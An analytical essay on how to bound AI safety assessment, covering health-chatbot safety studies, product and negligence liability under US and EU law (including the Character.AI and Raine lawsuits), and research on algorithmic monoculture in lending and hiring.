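Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, tested how much a safety rating changes when the rater has information about the user. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and money based on Reddit posts. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of imaginary clients with low, medium or high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client might be poor, isolated and chronically ill. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once for a particular client.

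The average rating of identical answers fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe") for highly vulnerable clients. For clients of medium vulnerability, the rating of health advice fell by about one point. For clients of low vulnerability, the generic rating was about right or slightly too harsh.

In a second experiment, Kempermann and colleagues tested whether the models would give better answers if clients said more about themselves, adding one, three or five personal facts to each question. The rating for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, leaving a gap of about a point between the two ways of rating. Adding the facts that professionals thought most relevant made no significant difference compared with adding those that users thought they would mention, since the two lists were nearly the same. The main weakness is that nobody checked o3's ratings against those of human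 experts, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, used the same scale on real conversations. They paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which included 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored the answers with and without a profile drawn from the person's earlier chats. Without the profile, it rated between 21% and 26% of conversations as high-risk, depending on the country. Adding the profile raised that share by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about one in four conversations previously rated safe was rated unsafe for the person asking. Ratings of fitness advice changed the most, because it had been rated among the safest kinds before the judge was given people's medical conditions.

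The participants came from a crowdsourcing site and do not represent their countries. An AI judge scored the risk, and nobody recorded whether anyone was harmed. The high-risk share rose with each newer model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, but the newer models may not have given worse advice. Each conversation took the score of its worst answer, so longer conversations had more chances to be rated high-risk. People may also bring harder questions to a model they trust.

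These results also somewhat complicate drawing the boundary at the deployment. All the conversations took place in ChatGPT, yet the risk varied from person to person. If an assessor must know the setting because it changes the harm, then by the same reasoning they must know the individual user. C might hold medical information that would help, but using it to judge every answer would raise privacy problems.

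### Chatbots alone and chatbots with people

The Oxford study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a model's score predicts its usefulness. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and four others had listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, and collected 600 responses for each group.

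They also gave the full scenarios straight to the models:

| Model | Named a relevant condition when working alone | Chose the right level of care when working alone | Mentioned a relevant condition when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers. This was partly because people left out information. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 opened with only part of what was needed. People also often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered about two conditions per conversation, of which only about a third were correct, and the conditions participants chose were not much more likely to be correct. Small differences in wording mattered too. Two people described a bleed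 on the brain in very similar terms, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

People in the control group, who mostly used search engines or health websites, were more likely to name a relevant condition. All the groups chose the right level of care about equally often, roughly 43% of the time. The study shows that the models' own scores were a poor guide to what people would do with the models, but it does not show that chatbots made people choose worse care.

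Bean and colleagues also tried two cheaper substitutes for human participants. Multiple-choice medical questions were a poor substitute, since a model could score above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%. They then had GPT-4o play the patient. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to people's success in it.

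The experiment ran in autumn 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best ones. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but thought it unclear whether users would benefit. Two later studies only partly answer that question, because neither repeated the Oxford comparison between a model alone and people using it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2026) used written cases to test a health feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The feature recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave the best answers of three models to questions about breathing problems, but all three underestimated the urgency of some cases.

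Users with training may do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. A hospital and an insurer could buy the same model and get different results, depending on who uses it.

The instructions that a deployer writes can matter too. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, gave recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic four cases that began with a vague message, such as one about a sore leg that might be a pulled muscle. Without instructions, the models gave home-care advice before learning anything more in 9 of 12 runs. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask about urgent signs first, this happened in none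 of the 12. One case involved a vomiting patient who needed insulin, and even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked her about long-term illness or medication. The study was very small, with only four cases, each run once per model and condition.

The message "chest hurt" was an exception because all three models began with emergency warnings even without the instruction. The invented patient might well have got better advice from them. Someone with a blood clot who thinks she has pulled a muscle may be in more danger.

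Kempermann and colleagues cite a scheme by Laura Weidinger and colleagues that covers all these findings. It divides safety evaluation into three layers: what the model can do, how people interact with it, and how it affects society as a whole. A test of whether A's model recognises heart attacks belongs to the first layer, and the Oxford experiment largely to the second. The third might include whether symptom chatbots send too many people to emergency departments. Studying a single deployment could not answer that question, so part of the scheme requires a wider boundary.

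### How far assessors can get

Some regulation is already based on how a system is used. The EU's rules for high-risk systems depend on a system's intended purpose, and older regulators are organised by sector. McDermid and colleagues give the example of Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, which would be responsible for an AI that plans ships' voyages. They want such agencies to handle uses in their own fields, and national AI regulators to handle direct uses of general-purpose models and risks that cross sectors, such as booking systems for every form of transport failing at once. Regulation by purpose works less well when no one has declared a purpose, as when participants in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study asked a general chatbot thousands of health questions.

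Kempermann and colleagues accept that it may also be impossible to test every combination of user and situation. They would start with highly vulnerable people in high-stakes situations, which seems sensible. Tests with people need not be very expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, or about £3,000 in all, though doctors' and researchers' time would have added much more. An insurer could afford a similar test before offering its members a symptom chatbot, while a shop would not need one for a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries.

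Smaller firms also often cannot see how the model works or stop it from changing. Hua and colleagues accessed OpenAI's model under the name "chat-latest", which refers to whichever version OpenAI currently offers. If B tested its chatbot through a name like that, its results could be out of date within weeks. A could help by keeping old versions available, announcing changes and telling B about known faults. But C would still have to find out whether its members understand the advice, since A cannot learn that from its own tests.

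Criminals will not assess their deployments. If someone runs a stolen or downloaded model on a private computer, no assessor will see it, and no hosting company can monitor the account. For this kind of misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal amounts to assessing the systems an attack would target, such as email systems. They concede that such defences place a large burden on everyone else. Where those defences are weak, testing the model before release may be the only assessment that comes in time.

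A rare fault can also go unnoticed by every deployer. Suppose A's model gives dangerously wrong advice in one conversation out of 50,000, and 1,000 firms each hold 5,000 conversations a year. About 100 people would receive the advice each year, but roughly nine firms in ten would have no cases, and most of the others would have only one, which they could reasonably treat as a one-off. A regulator that collected reports from all the firms might notice the pattern, provided the firms recorded which model they used.

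An assessor can just as easily lose sight of who is responsible. Assessing C's deployment reveals C's choices, including its decision not to provide a nurse, but an assessor who stopped there might put all the blame on C. Dobbe borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for people who are blamed for a system they barely control. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers should morally bear some of the cost of harmful uses, since they profit from the beneficial ones, but concluded in 2024 that the law had no tool to make developers do so.

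## The case for assessing the product

Product liability law may supply part of the tool that Narayanan and Kapoor found missing. It makes a company compensate people injured by its unsafe products, often even if the company took reasonable care. Courts applying it examine what the company sold.

Assessing the product helps an injured person. The patient with the tight chest knows which app she opened, even though she has probably never heard of A and cannot tell whether the false reassurance came from A's model, B's instructions or a missing leaflet. The app has a maker, a design, warnings and an expected use, so a court can compare what B sold with what B could have sold. If the law makes B pay for injuries, B also has a reason to test the whole chatbot and to buy its model from a developer that can show evidence of safety.

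### When a product is defective

American courts usually recognise three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect makes one item worse than its design, like a crack in a single bottle. A design defect affects every item, and a warning defect means the seller failed to tell people about a danger. Copies of a program are normally identical, so disputes about chatbots mostly concern design and warnings. To judge a design, some courts ask what safety an ordinary consumer would expect, while others ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm at an acceptable cost.

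A wrong answer is therefore not always a defect. If B's chatbot misjudges chest pain once in a million conversations, it may be as safe as anyone could expect. But a court could well find the design defective if the chatbot routinely reassures people before asking any questions, especially since adding a question would cost B almost nothing.

A component supplier is not automatically liable for harm caused by its customers' products. Under the component-part rule that many American courts follow, it is liable if its component was itself defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. For example, a company that makes sound electric motors is not usually liable for injuries from a badly designed saw, but it might be if its engineers helped design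 the saw.

The rule is harder to apply to a general-purpose model. People can judge a motor by its rated speed and load, but A's model has no single use, and a fault that hardly matters when the model drafts emails could kill someone who asks it about chest pain.

### The lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after the suicide of her teenage son, who had talked at length with characters on the company's app, Character.AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. Judges assume at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway was deciding only whether they could support a claim. She treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app itself rather than ideas its characters expressed.

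Garcia sued Google partly as an alleged maker of a component of the app. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the technology began inside Google and left with the new company. Google later licensed it, hired back key engineers and provided cloud services. Google objected that Garcia had not identified any Google part in the app or shown that Google helped to integrate one. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the judge thought the allegations were enough because Garcia had alleged that Google contributed technology to the app's design and gave its developer access to essential infrastructure. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that a Google spokesperson strongly disagreed with the ruling and denied that the company had made "any component part" of the app.

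In the Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), Garcia's lawyers described the core issue as whether the language model behind the chatbots was a defective product. No jury will decide that in Garcia's case, because Character.AI and Google agreed to settle it and four related cases, according to a January 2026 news report cited in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Character.AI has since gone bankrupt, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). The risk of bankruptcy is one reason claimants like to have a wealthy supplier in the case.

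The allegations against Google described an unusually close relationship. A, by contrast, sells access to its model on standard terms and may never have spoken to B's engineers. If the patient sued A in an American court, she would probably have to prove that the model itself was defective.

*Raine v. OpenAI* avoids that difficulty, because OpenAI both trained the model and sold the product. The parents of a 16-year-old boy filed the suit in a California state court in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. It still matters which law the court applies. Ramakrishnan wrote in 2026 that no state court had clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service. If it is a service, the parents would have to rely on ordinary negligence and show that OpenAI was careless.

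### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has settled that question in its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. The directive replaces a 1985 law and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies first supply or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text gave the date as 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026, so the new rules also cover products launched on the 9th.

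Suppose that B launches its symptom chatbot in the EU in January 2027 and the patient falls ill that spring. She would first have to show that the chatbot is a product. She could cite the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Under these, software is a product whether people install it or reach it through the cloud, and companies that provide AI systems count as manufacturers. But information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held, under the old law, that printing bad health advice did not make a newspaper defective. B could argue that a mistaken sentence from a chatbot is no different. The patient could reply that she is complaining about how the software behaves, specifically that it reassures people without asking about their symptoms. Judge Conway made a similar distinction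 in Florida, but nobody yet knows where European courts will draw the line.

Her heart damage counts because the Directive covers death and personal injury. It also covers medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or purely financial losses by themselves.

She would then have to show that the chatbot was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider all the circumstances, including the chatbot's design, the needs of its intended users and the use its maker could reasonably foresee. In the Oxford experiment, people often left out important symptoms, so B would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen a vague first message. B also could not rely on a line at the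 bottom of the screen telling users to see a doctor, because under the European Union's recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

Proving all this would be difficult for someone who has never seen the software's code. If her claim is plausible, a court can therefore order B to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs and test results. The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

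- B fails to disclose the evidence.
- B's product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. B can try to rebut any of these presumptions, for instance with medical evidence that her heart would have suffered the same damage even if she had gone straight to hospital.

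### Who would have to pay

B is liable as the chatbot's manufacturer. A is also liable if B integrated A's model into the chatbot as a component and a defect in the model made the chatbot defective. A's liability does not depend on how closely it worked with B, unlike under the second part of the American rule. But A can escape liability by proving that the defect came from B's design or from instructions B gave A. If B told the model to keep every reply short and calming, A would have a good defence.

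When both companies are liable, they are liable jointly and severally, so the patient can claim the full amount from either one. If her losses are €200,000 and B is bankrupt, she can collect all of it from A. A may then try to recover some of the money from B under national law, but A bears the loss if it can't. Neither a contract between the companies nor C's failure to provide a nurse can reduce her compensation, but a court may reduce it if she was partly at fault.

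A company that substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original maker's control, and then supplies it, also becomes a manufacturer. Where safety rules do not define a substantial modification, a change counts as one if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or changes or increases an existing one. Unlike the Commission's computing-power threshold for modified models, this test could cover a small amount of fine-tuning that makes a model less safe. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the harm came from a part it did not modify.

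Software makers also keep some responsibility after a sale. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that a defect probably arose later, but not if the defect was caused by an update, or the lack of a safety update, within its control. A substantial update counts as a new launch, so if B had launched its chatbot in 2025 and changed it substantially in 2027, the new rules would cover the changed version.

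### How many countries are ready

EU member states must write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that, less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken early steps, and five had made no publicly known progress.

Germany has since joined the first group. *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) gave 8 October as the date of the parliamentary vote, and a press release from that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), announced that the Bundestag had passed the law. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

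These delays could matter to the patient. A directive does not normally give one private party direct rights against another, so in a country without a new law she might have to rely on older rules, which a court would try to interpret in line with the Directive. The new national laws will also differ. Manufacturers can usually avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to deny them this defence. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to use the presumptions about proof.

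### Remedies that leave the model alone

Courts that examine a product may conclude that the model inside it was not to blame. In China, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, writing in March 2026, the court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that other parts of the system had drawn out the obscene replies. Although this was a criminal case, the court had the same choice of what to examine as in a product claim. If the developers' own additions caused the behaviour, removing the app solves most of the problem.

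Restricting the product works less well when the problem is in the model's weights. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, partly because of how OpenAI had collected and used personal data to train GPT-3.5, the model behind it. The authority allowed the service to return after OpenAI told people more about what it did with their data. Neither the ban nor the added notice changed GPT-3.5's parameters. Sun and colleagues point out that these restrictions applied to the service, while the personal data may already have become embedded in the model.

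Clearview AI, an American company, developed facial recognition software using up to three billion images. When regulators objected on privacy grounds, it argued that its algorithm was separate from its database of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent faces. That would make the algorithm a neutral tool, whatever the database contained. The company continued to operate in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences in privacy law. But if a regulator accepted Clearview's argument and ordered it to delete only the database, the remedy could fail because the company would still have an algorithm that had learned from the same images.

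### Would negligence work better?

Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, thinks that extending product liability to AI models may be justified on balance, but would rely mainly on negligence. Someone is negligent if they fail to take reasonable care and this causes injury that they should have foreseen. A court hearing such a claim against A could examine how A tested its model, protected the weights and chose its customers. The court would not need to find that the model was a defective product or that anything had been sold.

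Product liability may not cover several of the ways a model can cause harm. A developer might use a dangerous model only inside the company, fail to prevent its theft, publish it openly or customise it for one client. It might also carelessly give a very capable model to someone who should not have it. In that last case, the model could work exactly as its designers intended, so it would be hard to call defective.

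The EU's rules cover one of these situations better than the American rules Ramakrishnan discusses. A company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer, so an injured person may have a claim even if nobody bought the product. But a developer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, and the recitals protect a maker if someone else removed the product from the manufacturing process against the maker's will. This exception would probably cover a developer whose unreleased model was stolen, even if its security was poor.

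Ramakrishnan also worries that product law would focus jurors on the finished product, when the mistake may have been in a procedure, and on consumers, when the person hurt may be a bystander. He prefers negligence partly because it lets courts consider a model's benefits to people other than its maker and customers. Stricter kinds of liability might lead developers to withhold useful abilities, because they would pay for the harm but receive only part of the benefit.

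Negligence law also has gaps. If an AI sales agent defrauds a customer because its developer was careless, the customer may have no claim against anyone under current American law, since the duty to take care covers purely financial and emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should recognise a duty not to carelessly release an agent that does things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

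Proving negligence can be another obstacle. If a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide, the family may still have to pay to find out what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan proposes that when a malfunction is this obvious, a jury should be able to find the developer negligent without further evidence of carelessness. EU law similarly presumes that a product is defective when an obvious malfunction causes harm.

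Ramakrishnan's most serious concern also applies to product liability. A developer that investigates a new danger may create evidence for a future claimant, so the threat of being sued gives it a reason not to investigate. The EU has partly addressed this by basing the scientific-knowledge defence on what anyone could have discovered, so a manufacturer cannot plead its own ignorance. But a court cannot order a company to disclose the results of tests it never ran. He therefore concludes that governments or credibly neutral experts urgently need powers to check that developers are investigating and reducing risks.

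The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain of companies. The European Parliament's centrist parties disagree about bringing such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

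### Harm that never reaches a court

Product claims usually begin after somebody has been hurt. The prospect of paying compensation can make a company more careful beforehand, but only as far as it expects people to sue. Suppose a fault in B's chatbot causes 50 injuries a year, each worth €60,000 in compensation, and only one victim in ten realises that the chatbot was involved and makes a claim. B would expect to pay €300,000 a year for €3 million of harm. If fixing the fault costs €1 million a year, B saves money by not fixing it.

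Other harms have no victim who can make a claim. Someone who loses money to a phishing email is unlikely to learn which model wrote it. A propaganda campaign may affect an election without injuring any particular voter in a way that the Directive recognises. No company could pay the damages from a disaster such as an engineered pandemic, so testing the model before release matters far more than deciding afterwards whom to sue.

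Open-weight models cause a different problem, because the Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A free model can still be covered if a company supplies it as part of its business. But if A were a university group that gave its model away, and B built the model into a paid chatbot, the patient could claim from B for a defect in the model but not from A. If she had downloaded the weights and run them on her own computer, she might have no one to claim from. The exemption may be a reasonable way to protect volunteer developers, but it means that a widely used model could injure many people without any company being liable.

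### What the patient's claim would leave out

A successful claim would reveal much that neither a model test nor a study of C's members would. Lawyers could obtain B's instructions, its records of earlier complaints and whatever A had told B about the model's faults. But the case would still be about only one chatbot. Under the European Union's recitals, a court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, a rule meant particularly for life-sustaining medical devices. A court might apply this to another copy of B's chatbot, but the rule would be harder to apply to another firm's app on A's model, because that app has different instructions and filters.

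C might have little part in the case. If it had put its own name on the chatbot, it would count as a manufacturer and the patient could claim from it. If it offered the chatbot under B's name, it would probably be a distributor. Distributors are liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and they fail to name one, or their own supplier, within a month of being asked. C could therefore avoid liability under the Directive by giving the patient B's name and address, even though C decided to offer its members a chatbot without a nurse. To challenge that decision, she would have to bring a separate claim under national law.

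## The case for assessing the whole supply chain and its combined effects

A separate claim against C would still concern one patient and one chatbot. Suppose the patient had doubted the first answer and opened another company's app, which also ran on A's model and also told her to rest. A study of either app alone would find one mistake, and it would take a study of both to show that asking a second app had not protected her.

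People who want to assess the whole ecosystem think some harms arise only from the combined effects of many systems. They also want to count harms that occur before there is a model to test, such as harm to people who label disturbing text or whose photographs a developer collects without asking. Assessors would follow the supply chain upstream to the data and materials, and downstream to everyone affected by the model's uses.

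### Ten lenders and one model

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines **algorithmic monoculture** as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy every field planted with the same crop. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extends it to algorithms that are merely similar, for instance because they share training data. It calls the resulting harm **outcome homogenisation**, the extent to which the same people or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker they deal with.

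Suppose ten lenders each wrongly reject 10% of the applicants who would have repaid a loan, and everyone applies to all ten. If the lenders' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model and cut-off, the chance is one in ten. Out of a million good applicants, 100,000 would then be unable to borrow from any of the lenders, whereas independent errors would almost certainly leave nobody in that position.

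An auditor who assessed each lender separately would find a 10% error rate at every one, so every lender passes the same audit in both worlds. The average applicant also gets one wrongful rejection in both, but the rejections are spread differently. This matters because a first loan offer is usually worth far more to an applicant than a second.

Bommasani and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

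homogenisation = share of people whom every decision-maker fails ÷ product of the decision-makers' failure rates

Independent errors would produce a ratio of 1. For the ten lenders that share one model, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.1¹⁰, or one billion. The ratio helps to distinguish a tendency to fail the same people from ordinary inaccuracy, but it can be enormous even when hardly anyone is affected. The share of people whom every decision-maker fails is a better guide to the amount of harm.

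Kleinberg and Raghavan were mainly interested in a different loss, which falls on the decision-makers. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in a random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a shared algorithm that is more accurate. Under fairly general conditions, they show that both firms may choose the algorithm and end up with worse employees:

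1. If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second always gets the algorithm's second choice.
2. An equally accurate ranking of its own would serve that firm better, because when two rankings disagree about who is best, the first choice on either is better on average than the second.
3. The algorithm therefore has to be somewhat more accurate than a human before a firm whose rival uses it will want it too. Just above that point, both firms adopt it.
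4. At that point, each firm gains almost nothing from the algorithm. But each now has a rival that is better at picking candidates and leaves worse ones behind. On average, both would have hired better people if both had kept their human evaluators.

This can happen even when the algorithm is unbiased and each firm correctly judges it to be the more accurate tool.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

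Real lenders would probably buy from several suppliers, so the size of the problem depends on how often different models fail together. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems for recognising spoken commands, facial emotions and the sentiment of a text. In one speech test, three companies' systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of recordings, but all three failed on 12.9%.

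Improving the systems did little to reduce the errors that all three shared. When one company's system improved, only 10% of the improvement, on average, was on cases that both rivals got wrong, although these made up 27% of the cases it could have improved on. On one set of reviews, Amazon's system corrected 78 errors it shared with both rivals over a year, but made 78 new shared errors.

People also fail on the same cases. Toups and colleagues compared two models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions and found that the dermatologists' results were even more alike than the models'. But the models' shared failures exceeded the number expected by chance most clearly on the darkest skin, while the dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

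Those systems were older and narrower than today's language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third for random guesses. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so some agreement above chance is expected. But models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. The correlation between human forecasters'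 errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

All these comparisons are between pairs of language models, which can be misleading because pairwise results don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them. If their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on one question in eight. If the number of models that are wrong on each question is always odd, all three are wrong on one question in four, and if it is always even, all three are never wrong together.

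*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems. All 67 got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models had predicted 2.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 8%, and some of the 17 may be mistakes by the automatic marker.

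The format of the question made a large difference. For each multiple-choice science question, at least one model chose the right answer, perhaps by guessing. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of these questions, all the models failed on ten. A patient asking about her chest does not give the chatbot four answers to choose from, so the result without answer options is probably the better guide to her situation.

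Sharing a model does not always make outcomes more alike, though. In 2022 experiments, Bommasani and colleagues found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, but that the effect of sharing a general-purpose model depended on how each firm adapted it. Training only a small final layer on top of the model led to more shared failures than fine-tuning the model. Two health apps built on A's model might therefore fail together much more or much less often than A's tests would suggest.

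### Evidence from hiring

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same CVs for the same job, about 20% got no interview. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable.

An employer that audited its own model might find a modest bias without learning that nearly every other employer's model had the same one. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten open models, each from a different company, before and after post-training. The models chose between pairs of invented applicants for jobs in 76 occupations, with names and graduation dates changed to signal race, gender and age. At least nine of the ten models tended to reject the same applicant in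 5.6% of cases before post-training and 17.3% afterwards. Most of the increase seems to have come from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which employers would welcome. But rejection by at least nine models affected 20.1% of older applicants and only 14.5% of younger ones, and eight of the ten models had become less favourable to older people during post-training.

The best evidence from real applicants concerns an older kind of algorithm. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers through pymetrics, which scored applicants on how they played online games. Of those who applied for four positions, pymetrics' algorithms recommended rejecting 10% from all four. If each position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, the figure would have been roughly 3%. Among those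 who applied for ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, also more than chance would predict.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. The number of applicants whom every company rejected was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in many ways, so a shared vendor may not explain the whole gap. Pymetrics also reused a person's game results for up to 330 days, which would make repeated rejection more likely. When the researchers had Pymetrics score a sample of 939 applicants with 495 of its models, 52 of the models recommended even the least successful applicant, though some people would have had to apply very widely to get a recommendation.

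The same data show that a wide boundary can hide harm. American regulators may investigate when one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Across all of pymetrics's positions, the rate for Black applicants was about nine-tenths of the rate for white applicants, so the company passed this test. When Bommasani and colleagues analysed each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. Anyone assessing an ecosystem therefore needs to keep the results for its parts separate.

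### What if the number of jobs is fixed?

Raghavan has since co-written the strongest reply to these worries, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan point out that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without a job no matter which algorithms the employers use. A firm whose favourite candidate has taken another job will hire the next person on its list, so someone rejected by one firm may still be hired by another. The result with the ten lenders depends on each lender keeping the same cut-off whatever the others do. In hiring, this means assuming there are more jobs when employers use different algorithms.

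They also doubt that a shared algorithm is more likely to shut out a whole social group. One biased algorithm used everywhere could do so, but a mixture of algorithms can also leave a group without jobs, even if none of them ranks that group's members last. A single algorithm is also easier to check for bias than the combined results of ninety.

Other work suggests that monoculture has modest costs and some benefits. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that the overall danger does not seem grave. In the simulations by Kim and colleagues, applicants who found work were more likely to get an employer they liked when all firms used the same model, because they had several offers to choose from. People with time to send dozens of applications also had less of an advantage.

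The point about fixed numbers is convincing for jobs, but less so where nothing is scarce. A lender with enough money can lend to everyone above its cut-off, and giving one patient correct advice doesn't leave less for the next. If ten health apps all miss the same warning sign, no other patient benefits from the error. So the case for looking at combined effects is probably stronger for the symptom chatbot than for hiring, which most of the research has focused on.

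Hedden and Raghavan take another objection more seriously. If everyone learns from the same records, a good candidate who starts poorly may never get another chance, so nobody discovers the mistake. In their simulations, separate groups that did not share information were collectively better at identifying the better of two options.

### Harm before the model exists

AI assurance, which means testing, auditing and certifying AI, usually begins once there is a model or system to examine. Suppose A could produce the same weights in two ways. In one, it pays its data labellers well and gets permission to use its training text. In the other, it hires the cheapest contractor and copies text without permission. Tests of the model, B's chatbot and C's deployment would give the same results either way.

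Data labelling can harm the people who do it while making a product look safer. In January 2023, Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that workers in Kenya had earned between about $1.32 and $2 an hour labelling text for OpenAI, including graphic descriptions of child sexual abuse. The workers he interviewed said the job had mentally scarred them. OpenAI wanted the labels to train a detector that would help keep such material out of ChatGPT. Testing only the finished product would show the improvement from the detector but miss the harm to the labellers.

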